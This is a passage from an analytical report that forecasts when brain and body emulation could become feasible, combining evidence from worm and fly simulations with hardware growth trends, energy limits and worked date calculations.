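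Wang and Aimone similarly reason that today's largest computers are in the right range for modelling every synapse, because Lu's run had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of an exascale machine. That is reasonable as a conclusion about size, but it doesn't show that those computers could run the model in real time. Also, by Wang and Aimone's own estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses in the brain, Lu's run had closer to a twentieth of them.

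The human-sized models have faced only weak tests of accuracy. Lu's group fitted its network to brain scans that measure blood oxygen, taken at rest and during a visual task. Blood oxygen changes over seconds and reflects the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons, so networks with very different spikes could fit the same scan. Feng's team compared a normal version of its model with an epileptic one, using the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four of its roughly 20,000 blocks of tissue. The epileptic version looked more irregular, as one might hope, but the team didn't compare it with a patient's neurons. The team also acknowledges an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and brain scans.

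### Testing models of the worm

Much better tests are possible in *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Researchers can film the worm's movements and compare them with those of a simulated body. They can also give the worm a protein that glows when a neuron's calcium rises, which shows roughly how active each cell is. In one set of recordings, experimenters followed about 150 neurons in the heads of about 60 freely moving worms, taking 1.7 measurements a second.

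OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, compares its model with both kinds of data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model reproduces basic crawling but not the worm's full behaviour, such as learning or finding its way to food. In the version they describe, the neurons drive the body but receive no sensory signals back. Few of the worm's ion channels have direct electrical measurements, so the modellers had to use values from other animals.

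BAAIWorm, from 2024, closes that loop. Its 136 neurons have compartments less than two micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel. They control a 96-muscle body that zigzags towards food. When the modellers removed the connections between neurons, forward movement broke down, so the movement depends on the simulated network. This makes BAAIWorm a better test than Eon's simulated fly, which uses ready-made gaits.

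The match to neural activity is less impressive. The modellers measured how closely each pair of neurons' activity rose and fell together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and compared the model's values with those from observed activity. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28. They had adjusted the synapses to reproduce the observed activity, so this result mostly shows that the model can fit the data. Only five of the neuron models had been compared with electrical recordings from single cells.

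In 2024, Simeon and colleagues predicted worms' neural activity without a biophysical model of the neurons, by training ordinary artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best networks predicted activity for up to about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated from how quickly more data reduced the error that predicting 180 time steps, about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Like any surrogate, these networks can predict activity without reproducing its causes.

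Experiments that interfere with neurons give more direct evidence of those causes. In a 2023 study described in Zanichelli's report, Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring map, partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses, so a model with every synapse in the right place could still get the responses wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides, the best-studied of these chemicals in the worm.

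The correct wiring is also somewhat uncertain, because up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. A model built from one worm's wiring and tested against another's activity could therefore fail even if its level of detail were adequate.

### Testing models of the fly

Updating the roughly 140,000 neurons of a fruit fly's brain with an integrate-and-fire model takes about 7 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues note that one graphics processor can simulate an insect-sized nervous system. In May 2026 the Allen Institute described the existing models of nearly all the neurons in worms and flies as basic.

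The best-known of these fly models comes from a group led by Philip Shiu, who co-wrote Zanichelli's report. It uses integrate-and-fire neurons and the wiring map of a fly's brain. In 2024 the group activated the model's taste neurons and compared the responses of its other neurons with experiments on real flies. The model correctly predicted neurons involved in feeding, and the group did similar work on grooming. These predictions are stronger evidence than a lifelike walk, because they concern particular neurons that an experimenter can switch on or off. They also suggest that some circuits can be simulated without much detail. But both behaviours involve fairly direct paths from a sensation to a movement, so we can't infer much from them about slower processes such as learning or hunger.

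Models of the rest of the fly's brain are difficult to test because the recordings are poor. Air-filled tubes that carry oxygen through the brain scatter and distort light. One group removed some of these tubes and scanned the whole brain 28 times a second, but each measured spot was ten micrometres deep, while a typical neuron's cell body is two to six micrometres across. Such recordings often can't separate neighbouring cells, so they can't show whether a model accurately reproduces each neuron's activity.

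Energy use provides a cruder check. From the oxygen a fly's brain consumes, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that its neurons can't average more than about four spikes a second, and probably fire less often. A fly model whose neurons averaged 20 spikes a second would almost certainly be wrong, even if its simulated body walked realistically.

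## Measuring how fast hardware improves

A forecast also needs a rate of improvement, and people use "Moore's Law" to mean several very different rates. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he slowed his projection to a doubling every two years, the version people usually quote. Both rates describe the number of components, not speed, price or electricity use.

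Computing was getting cheaper before chips existed. The economist William Nordhaus compared machines going back to the 1800s. In his data, as Sandberg and Bostrom plot them, the amount of computing a dollar could buy hardly changed until about 1940 and then grew tenfold every 5.6 years. It kept growing as engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, which gives some reason to expect growth to continue after today's chips are replaced. But the pace has varied. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted curves to 20-year stretches of a similar price record, they found that a tenfold improvement took roughly 3.5, 4.4 or 8.7 years, with the slowest growth in the 1970s and 1980s. At these rates, a millionfold improvement would take between 21 and 52 years.

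### The rates today

A measure that grows by a fraction g each year takes 1 ÷ log₁₀(1 + g) years to increase tenfold. At 49% a year, for example, it takes 1 ÷ 0.173, or 5.8 years.

Computing per dollar rose by an average of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, or tenfold about every 5.8 years, according to the latest estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch divides the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, which means a tenfold gain every 4.5 to 7.5 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years with one big jump is a short record to extend over decades, but a longer comparison gives nearly the same rate. Nvidia's GB300,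 on sale since 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold in nine years, or tenfold every 5.7 years.

Other data give very different rates. An older comparison by Epoch AI lists 9.8 years as the time it takes the FLOP/s per dollar of top graphics processors to grow tenfold. It lists 3.6 years for "Huang's law", a claim, named after Nvidia's chief executive, about the speed of graphics processors.

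The speed of a single AI chip grows by 36% a year, or tenfold in 7.5 years, according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Zanichelli and colleagues report a faster rise in arithmetic speed, tenfold in 4.2 years. Part of the difference may be that Rahman measured only 16-bit arithmetic, while chips also gain speed by switching to shorter numbers. Computing per watt grows tenfold in 6.8 years at the rate given in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

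The largest AI clusters grow much faster, because their owners keep adding chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the chips also became 40% more efficient each year, the computing power of the largest site grew tenfold in about two years. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site known in November 2026, had computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If it does, the increase from Colossus 2 will match a rate of tenfold growth about every three years.

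The usual record for scientific machines is the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners report their speed. It has appeared twice a year since 1993. Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos National Laboratory, led the June 2008 list at 1.026 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (TOP500, 2008). LineShine entered the June 2026 list in first place at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (TOP500, 2026). The top speed on the list therefore grew by a factor of about 2,140 in 18 years.

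| What grows | Growth | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's 1975 rate) | doubles every 2 years | 6.6 years |
| Speed of one AI chip, 16-bit | 36% a year | 7.5 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 49% a year | 5.8 years |
| AI chip FLOP/s per watt | 40% a year | 6.8 years |
| Fastest listed supercomputer, 64-bit | 2,140 times in 18 years | 5.4 years |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | doubles every 10 months | 2.8 years |
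| Computing power of the largest AI cluster | about 3.2 times a year | about 2 years |

### What the end of Dennard scaling changed

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and needed less power. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacity to store charge, V the voltage and f the number of times it switches per second. Suppose engineers make a transistor 1.4 times smaller in each direction. C falls by a factor of 1.4, and engineers could lower V by the same factor and raise f by it. The power then falls by 1.4 × 1.4² ÷ 1.4, which is about 2. Twice as many transistors fit on the same area, so the chip as a whole gets no hotter, although it is 1.4 times faster and has twice as many parts.

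This stopped working in the mid-2000s. At very low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are off, so engineers could not keep lowering V. With V fixed, the same shrinkage leaves the power per transistor unchanged, so a chip with twice as many transistors gives off twice the heat. Manufacturers responded by holding the clock speed roughly steady and putting more processor cores on each chip.

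Roadrunner's main processors ran at 3.2 gigahertz, while LineShine's run at only 1.55. LineShine is still faster because it has 113 times as many cores, and each core does about 40 times as much arithmetic per clock cycle. These gains help a program that can divide its work among millions of cores, but they do much less for one that has to run its time steps in quick succession, such as the simulation of the arteries or of individual atoms.

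The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the slowdown in the TOP500's growth to 2008 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling. Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap that same year.

### How the roadmap's rates turned out

Sandberg and Bostrom give three estimates of how long processing power per dollar takes to grow tenfold: 3.7 years based on the price and performance of supercomputers, 3.9 years based on the speed of supercomputers, and 6.4 years based on ordinary computers.

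Despite its name, the first contains no record of prices. It combines the growth in speed on the TOP500 from 1993 to 2008, which was tenfold every 3.7 years, with a starting point based on Roadrunner's speed and a price of about $100 million. This amounts to assuming that the fastest machine would always cost the same. The $100 million figure was only slightly low, since *IBM Computer Achieves Petaflop Performance* (Jackson and Jackson, 2008) put the price at around $130 million.

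The roadmap also gives two different speeds for Roadrunner. A footnote lists an achieved speed of 1.7 petaflops, or 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but an appendix uses 1.026 petaflops. The TOP500 list confirms the appendix's figure, and the footnote's exceeds even the machine's theoretical peak of 1.376 petaflops. The difference equals less than a year of progress at the roadmap's own rate.

The error in the rate was much bigger. If the fastest machine had kept improving tenfold every 3.7 years, it would have reached 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s by June 2026, 34 times LineShine's speed. El Capitan took first place in November 2024 at 1.742 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*. By then, the time per tenfold improvement, measured from Roadrunner, had lengthened to 5.1 years. With LineShine it is 5.4 years, or 5.5 if measured to November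 2026, when LineShine was still first and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reported no change in the top ten.

The 3.9-year rate did worse. Sandberg and Bostrom applied it to the slowest machine on the list, reasoning that a brain emulation project could probably get to use one. TOP500's *Highlights* (2008) lists the slowest machine at 9.0 × 10¹² FLOP/s in June 2008, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) lists the slowest at 2.857 × 10¹⁵ in November 2026. The slowest machine's speed therefore grew tenfold every 7.4 years, and it is now about 160 times slower than the roadmap's formula predicts. The combined speed of all 500 machines grew from 1.17 × 10¹⁶ to 1.957 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or tenfold every 5.7 years.

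Sandberg and Bostrom had the bad luck to fit their curve in 2008, at the end of an unusually steep stretch of growth. The combined speed of the TOP500 list grew 2.4-fold in the year to June 2008. TOP500 attributed some of that growth to a rapid switch to four-core chips, which its test program uses very well.

More recent lists have the opposite problem, because their growth slowed while chips kept improving. TOP500 (2020) already described a flattening curve, with an entry level of 1.32 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. From then until November 2026, the entry level grew so slowly that a tenfold increase would take 18 years. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that only 27 machines were new in November 2026, the fewest ever, and that the organisers blame the AI boom, in which a few large companies buy most of the available parts. By Epoch AI's count, the computing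 power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The list also leaves out machines whose owners don't report them. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, has said that two unreported Chinese machines may have been faster than Frontier, the American leader at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*. Even a secret machine twice as fast as LineShine, built by June 2026, would only shorten the tenfold time since 2008 from 5.4 years to 5.0.

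The slowest of the roadmap's rates, a tenfold improvement every 6.4 years, has held up best. It lies inside Epoch's range of 4.5 to 7.5 years for AI chips, although the two measure slightly different things. Sandberg and Bostrom started from instructions per second per dollar, which grew tenfold in 5.6 years, and lengthened this to 6.4 years because floating-point speed had grown a little more slowly. They had also measured floating-point speed per dollar directly and got 7.7 years, from noisier data.

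### Short numbers and long ones

A computer that works with shorter numbers can do more operations per second. TOP500's test, Linpack, solves a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 decimal digits. AI programs usually need far fewer digits, so chip makers have added circuits for numbers of 16, 8 and even 4 bits, which allow only 16 different values.

Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives three speeds for one machine, Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory:

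| Length of the numbers | Speed of Lux (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| 64 bits | 3.17 × 10¹⁷ |
| 8 bits | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4 bits | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

The fastest figure is 126 times the slowest. A forecaster who compared a requirement in 64-bit operations with Lux's 4-bit speed would predict a date about 14 years too early, assuming Moore's usual rate. Precision can also change the rankings. LineShine is faster than El Capitan at 64 bits but slower on a test that permits mixed precision, where it reaches 7.92 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s against El Capitan's 1.67 × 10¹⁹.

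The extra digits matter when a program adds up many tiny changes. If a simulated heart cell is at −85 millivolts and its voltage is rising by 1 millivolt per millisecond, a program with a time step of 0.005 milliseconds has to add 0.005 millivolts at each step. In the standard 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 85 are 0.0625 apart, so the program rounds the result back to −85 every time. The voltage stays constant and the simulated cell never beats.

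Programmers can often avoid this by keeping the running total in a longer format and doing the rest of the arithmetic in a shorter one. The noise in real brain tissue also suggests that seven or eight bits are enough to store some signals, though not to compute the sums that produce them. A surrogate model is usually a neural network, so it could probably use the AI circuits directly. Which speed to use therefore depends on the program. For most organ and molecular simulations run so far, the 64-bit or 32-bit figure is safer.

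There are two common ways to make a trend comparable across chips. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so one 64-bit operation counts as much as eight 8-bit ones. This weighting only partly makes chips comparable. Lux still does eight times as much weighted work at 8 bits as at 64, because its designers gave more of the chip to AI. A trend in AI chips can therefore keep rising even if 64-bit speed per dollar does not improve.

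Linpack is also an easy test. On HPCG, a companion test that depends more on memory and communication, LineShine reaches 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of its Linpack speed.

### Growth that comes from bigger budgets

The fastest machine can also improve because somebody pays for a bigger one. TOP500 lists the power that each machine draws, which gives a rough idea of its size. Roadrunner drew 2.3 megawatts and LineShine draws 42.2, so the gain in speed splits into two parts:

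2,140 times the speed = 119 times the FLOP/s per watt × 18 times the power

If power use had stayed the same, speed would have grown tenfold every 8.7 years instead of every 5.4. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity costs about $37 million for LineShine, compared with $2 million for Roadrunner.

This trap affects the roadmap's best-known table, which lists the earliest year for each level of brain emulation. One column is based on ordinary computers and another on supercomputers, both supposedly for a budget of $1 million. The supercomputer dates fit the roadmap's own formula only if one starts from the full speed in 2008 of Roadrunner, a machine that cost at least $100 million. Since $1 million would buy a hundredth of that speed, at 3.7 years per factor of ten all the dates in that column should be about seven years later. For a network of spiking neurons, for example, the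 table has 2019 where the formula gives 2026.

A larger budget can be a valid reason to move a forecast earlier. If a government will spend $1 billion where a laboratory would spend $1 million, the date moves earlier by the time hardware takes to improve a thousandfold per dollar. But this happens only once, and extending a trend that includes growing budgets assumes that they will keep growing. If a data centre started at one gigawatt and doubled its power every ten months, in about twelve years it would use energy as fast as the whole world does now.

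### Where the energy runs out

Available power limits how far a trend in FLOP/s could continue. The world uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. LineShine achieves 5.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per watt. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The last column below assumes that each operation erases only one bit, although real 64-bit arithmetic erases many more.

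| Whole-body simulation | Requirement (FLOP/s) | Power at LineShine's efficiency (watts) | Power at Landauer's limit (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs, electrical activity | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10⁷ | 0.009 |
| Cells as well-stirred tanks | 9 × 10²³ | 2 × 10¹³ | 3,000 |
| Cells with molecules in position, by number | 6 × 10²⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Cells with molecules in position, by volume | 2 × 10³³ | 4 × 10²² | 6 × 10¹² |
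| Single molecules | 5 × 10⁴⁴ | 10³⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Single atoms | 3.5 × 10⁴⁶ | 7 × 10³⁵ | 10²⁶ |

For single molecules, the minimum is

5 × 10⁴⁴ operations a second × 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules = 1.5 × 10²⁴ watts

At Landauer's limit, simulating one person's molecules would take 75 billion times the world's energy use, or about 0.4% of the Sun's output. On hardware like LineShine's, it would take the output of about 25 million Suns. Simulating the body atom by atom would take over a quarter of the Sun's output even at the limit. Cooling the computer lowers Landauer's limit in proportion to temperature, but at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, the molecular simulation would still need about 700 million times the world's energy use.

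For simulations at the level of organs or well-stirred cells, hardware efficiency can still improve a great deal before it reaches physical limits. LineShine uses about 6 billion times Landauer's minimum energy if each operation erases one bit, or about 100 million times if each erases 64 bits. If efficiency improves tenfold every 6.6 to 8.7 years, it could keep improving for another 50 to 85 years before it reaches that minimum. Practical obstacles may arise long before then. According to a 2004 study cited by Sandberg and Bostrom, heat would limit large machines of the existing kind to somewhere between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP/s. The leading machines are now in that range.

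The usual reply is that reversible computers would avoid the limit by erasing almost nothing. Molecular dynamics is unusually well suited to this because a program can undo a time step. It subtracts the distance each atom moved, recalculates the forces at the old positions, and subtracts the change in velocity. The new state contains everything needed to recover the old one except what is lost to rounding, and a programmer can make the rounding reversible too. In principle, a reversible computer could simulate a body's molecules with far less than 10²⁴ watts.

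No such computer is close to being built. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the best reversible circuits in 2008 still gave off about a hundred times the theoretical minimum of heat. They list several designs that might do better, including circuits that work only at very low temperatures and microscopic mechanical rods that would require a way to build things molecule by molecule. All ten machines at the top of the 2026 lists use conventional processors. Reversible circuits also generally save energy by switching slowly, so reaching a given speed takes more of them.

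Even a perfect reversible computer would have to store data on every molecule. At the roadmap's 31 bytes per molecule, a body's 5 × 10²⁶ molecules would require 1.6 × 10²⁸ bytes, more than a trillion times LineShine's memory.

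## Turning a requirement and a trend into a date

Suppose a fixed sum of money buys M FLOP/s today, and the amount it buys grows tenfold every T years. After t years the same sum buys M × 10^(t/T). A simulation becomes affordable in real time when this equals its requirement, R. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives t/T = log₁₀(R ÷ M), so

date = today + T × log₁₀(R ÷ M)

The logarithm is the number of tenfold increases in computing power still needed. If a simulation needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and the budget buys 10¹⁵, it will take three tenfold increases, and at six years each the wait is 18 years.

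### Four dates for one million dollars

This section uses a budget of $1 million, as the 2008 roadmap does. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of a typical leading supercomputer at $600 million. At that price, El Capitan's 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s works out to about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per $1 million. This figure may be a little low because El Capitan dates from 2024, but doubling it would bring the dates forward by less than three years.

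Epoch AI's latest estimate is that AI chips' performance per dollar grows tenfold every 5.8 years. In the price record behind the roadmap, the tenfold time was 8.7 years over the slowest 20-year stretch. For an electrophysiological brain, R ÷ M is 10²¹ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁵), or about 330,000. The base-10 logarithm of that is 5.5, so at Epoch AI's rate, reaching the requirement would take 5.5 × 5.8, or about 32, years.

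| Simulation | Requirement (FLOP/s) | Factors of ten missing | Date if T = 5.8 years | Date if T = 8.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate body | 10¹⁴ | −1.5 | already affordable | already affordable |
| Brain, spiking network | 10¹⁹ | 3.5 | 2046 | 2057 |
| Brain, electrophysiology | 10²¹ | 5.5 | 2058 | 2074 |
| Whole body, single molecules | 5 × 10⁴⁴ | 29.2 | 2195 | 2280 |

The number of missing factors is negative for the adequate body because $1 million already buys 30 times the computing it needs. Adding a realistic environment would bring the total to as much as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, still within the budget. The figure for a spiking brain comes from the roadmap, with its multiplication corrected. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, an online summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), also gives about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a human-scale simulation.

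The dates for a molecular body are only arithmetic, because nothing in the formula stops the trend when the energy runs out.

A budget of $1 billion removes three of the missing factors of ten, which moves every date 17 or 26 years earlier. Simulation of the spiking brain then becomes possible around 2030, and of the electrophysiological brain between 2041 and 2048. But the brain simulations timed so far have run at only 1 or 2% of their machines' rated speed. A program that runs at 1% needs a machine 100 times faster than the operation count alone would require, which adds 12 or 17 years.

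A timed run can replace the count. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the human-sized network Lu's group ran in 2024 was 120 times slower than real time. A machine of the same price would have to be 120 times faster to run it in real time, which is an improvement of 2.1 factors of ten (log₁₀ 120). At the two rates above, such a machine would arrive in 2036 or 2042. But Schons attributes the slowness mainly to messages passing between processors, and the speed of those links takes 13.7 years to grow tenfold. On that trend, the date is about 2052.

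### Whether the exact requirement matters

Sandberg and Bostrom knew that their requirements were debatable, but they made a good case that "exact numbers are not necessary", because a tenfold increase in complexity adds only about five years to the date. Five years is roughly midway between their two tenfold times, 3.7 and 6.4 years.

The reply depends on exponential growth. If computers instead gained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s every year, a requirement of 10¹⁶ would take ten years to reach and a requirement of 10¹⁷ would take a hundred. With exponential growth, the larger requirement takes only one tenfold time longer. Many disputes about the brain therefore make little difference to the date. Assuming 100 billion neurons instead of 86 billion delays it by four months, and assuming 10¹⁵ synapses instead of 10¹⁴ by five years.

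The choice of level is a much bigger source of error, as the roadmap's own dates for $1 million show:

| Level of detail | Printed requirement (FLOP/s) | Fast trend (T = 3.7) | Slow trend (T = 6.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Metabolites | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7. Proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| 9. Location of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
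| 10. Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The dates on the fast trend are all about seven years too early for a $1 million machine, because they start from a much more expensive one, but this doesn't affect the gaps between them. Spiking networks and metabolites, the two ends of the range favoured at the 2007 workshop, are seven orders of magnitude apart, or 25 years on the fast trend and 45 on the slow one. Anyone unsure of both the level of detail and the trend could only have said "between 2019 and 2087". If single molecules matter, the date moves to 2111 on the fast trend or 2201 on the slow one.

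The corrected figures narrow the gap somewhat. Simulating the brain's spiking networks takes 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and simulating its metabolites may take only 10²¹ to 10²³ if most of the brain's chemistry is slow. The gap would then be two to four orders of magnitude, or 12 to 35 years at the two growth rates used for the worked dates.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are enough. With the corrected requirement and today's rates, their conclusion still holds for a budget of $1 billion, but not for $1 million.

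The general rule is that not knowing the requirement spreads the date over

T × log₁₀(highest plausible requirement ÷ lowest plausible requirement)

If someone has settled the purpose and the level of the simulation, and the computing requirement is still uncertain by a factor of 100, the date is uncertain by 12 or 17 years. That is wide, but a laboratory could still plan around it. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the roadmap's range for a human brain, 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, which spreads the date over 87 or 130 years. For "a human body" with no stated purpose, the requirement ranges from 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, which spreads the date over 178 or 267 years. The earliest date has already passed and the latest is in the 23rd century, so the forecast rules out almost nothing.

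Some narrower questions still have answers. Simulating a body at the molecular level for $1 million by 2100 would require hardware to improve tenfold every 2.5 years for 74 years, much faster than price and performance have ever improved over so long a period. The delay between simulating a mouse brain and a human brain is also fairly predictable. By the roadmap's estimate, a mouse brain has about 0.1% of a human brain's synapses. If the computing required grows in proportion to synapses, hardware must improve a thousandfold between the two simulations, which would take 17 or 26 years at today's rates. This holds at any level of detail, provided the same level is enough for both species and the budget doesn't change.

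### How two errors multiply

The wait is the number of tenfold increases in computing power still needed, multiplied by the years each one takes. Both numbers are uncertain, and their errors multiply. If a simulation needs five more tenfold increases and each takes six years, the wait is 5 × 6, or 30 years. If the requirement is actually a thousand times higher, three more increases are needed, and the wait becomes 8 × 6, or 48 years. If only the trend is wrong and each increase takes nine years, the wait becomes 5 × 9, or 45 years.

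If both are wrong, the wait is 8 × 9, or 72 years. Separately, the errors added 18 and 15 years, but together they add 42. The extra nine years come from the three additional factors of ten, each of which takes three years longer at the slower rate.

Equal errors in the other direction would leave two factors of ten at three years each, a wait of six years. The forecast of 30 years could therefore be 24 years too late or 42 years too early. A range of "30 years, give or take 20" would hide this asymmetry. The trend matters more for distant dates, because an error of one year in the tenfold time shifts the date for a spiking brain by 3.5 years and the date for a molecular body by 29.

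### Sandberg's hundred thousand futures

A Monte Carlo model can handle several uncertain inputs by drawing a random value for each, calculating the outcome, and repeating this many times. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) generates 100,000 scenarios for emulating a human brain in real time. In each scenario, the emulation arrives when the last of three things is ready: the hardware, a way to scan a brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

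| Input | How the model draws it |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | a bell curve centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level |
| Budget for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely |
| Hardware trend | a curve fitted to a random resample of historical records |
| Start of serious scanning research | any time in the next 30 years |
| Time to develop scanning | about 10 years from that start, with a standard deviation of 10 |
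| Time to develop the neuroscience | from the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

The roadmap's table gives the requirement for each level. In the main version, the hardware curve is S-shaped because Sandberg assumes physical limits will eventually slow progress. He refits it each time to a slightly different selection of the data, so some curves level off early and others keep rising for a century.

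Half of the successful scenarios arrive before 2064, and only 2.4% arrive before 2040. Sandberg also ran the model with Nordhaus's older hardware records, and with a plain exponential instead of the S-shaped curve.

| Hardware data and curve | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Scenarios in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, S-shaped | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% |
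| Nordhaus, S-shaped | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | none, since the curve has no ceiling |

The medians leave out the scenarios that fail. If the failures are counted, half of all scenarios in the main version succeed by the early 2070s. With Nordhaus's data, half never succeed, even though the published median is five years earlier than in the main version.

Sandberg writes that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically". That is fair for his broad conclusion that the chance of emulation could go from negligible to important within a few decades, but the date changes so much that the middle halves of the first and third versions don't overlap. Surprisingly, the version with a physical ceiling gives the earlier date, because its S-shaped curves follow the rapid progress after 2000 before they level off, while the exponential follows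 the slower average of the whole record.

The assumption about levels matters at least as much. Moving its centre from electrophysiology to metabolites would multiply the typical requirement by 1,000 and delay any scenario in which hardware arrives last by the time hardware takes to improve tenfold three times. The bell curve also almost excludes the finer levels. If its centre is at level 5 or 6 and its standard deviation is one level, between 0.1% and 2% of draws reach level 8, although some people at the workshop thought that level or the next might be needed. Level 10, which simulates single molecules, hardly ever comes up. The median hardware curve would never reach it, because even after the curve levels off, $1 billion would buy only about one ten-millionth of the computing needed. A forecaster who thought there was a 30% chance that single molecules matter would therefore have to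 add nearly 30% of all scenarios to the failures.

The units may also be wrong. Sandberg equates protein-level simulation with roughly 10²⁷ MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10³³ instructions a second. The roadmap's figure for proteins is 10²⁶ FLOP/s. He may only have mislabelled the result. But if the program itself counted single operations as millions, its requirements were a million times too high and, at 5.8 years per factor of ten, its hardware dates were about 35 years too late.

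Sandberg advises taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses. It is useful mainly because anyone can change a guess and see how the date changes. It can't reduce the uncertainty about the level, because the 100,000 draws all come from a distribution that one person chose after an informal poll.

### A requirement that moves

The formula treats the requirement as fixed, but programmers can lower it without new hardware. A spiking network that skips idle synapses needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁹. For a budget of $1 million, this reduction moves the date from 2046 to 2029 on the faster trend and from 2057 to 2031 on the slower one.

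The saving applies only to arithmetic, and 10¹⁵ synapses still take about 16 petabytes of memory. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, so $1 million buys about 9 terabytes, which is too little by 3.2 factors of ten. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 and find that memory grew 540-fold in 20 years, while arithmetic speed grew 42,400-fold. If the two machines cost about the same, memory per dollar grew tenfold every 7.3 years, and at that rate $1 million will buy enough around 2050. The hardware date is the later of the dates for arithmetic and memory, so on this budget the clever program brings it almost no closer unless it also reduces the amount of data stored.

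The roadmap projected the opposite, with enough memory for a metabolite-level brain simulation in 2029 but enough processing power only in 2044 at the earliest. Sandberg's model leaves out storage because it also assumes that processing power will be the limit.

Steady improvement in software would work like a second hardware trend. If better algorithms cut the requirement tenfold every S years, the combined tenfold time is

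1 ÷ (1/T + 1/S)

If T is 5.8 years and S is ten, this is 3.7 years, and the arithmetic for an electrophysiological brain becomes affordable in 2046 instead of 2058. The ten-year figure is invented, because nobody has measured such a trend for brain models. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed no algorithmic improvement, which they called conservative. They added that if models appear whose computing needs grow more slowly than their size, computing power would probably stop being the limiting factor.

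New discoveries in biology can raise the requirement again. Schons gives the example of scientists discovering that an accurate model of a neuron needs hundreds of kinds of molecular information instead of a few. Zanichelli and colleagues analyse two human-brain scenarios, and the more detailed one has five compartments per neuron and synapses that change over short periods. It omits neuromodulators, glia and the long-term changes that form memories, and they say that highly detailed models could need hundreds of compartments. Going from five compartments to 500 would multiply the arithmetic inside neurons by 100, which would delay the date by 12 or 17 years if that arithmetic makes up most of the computation.

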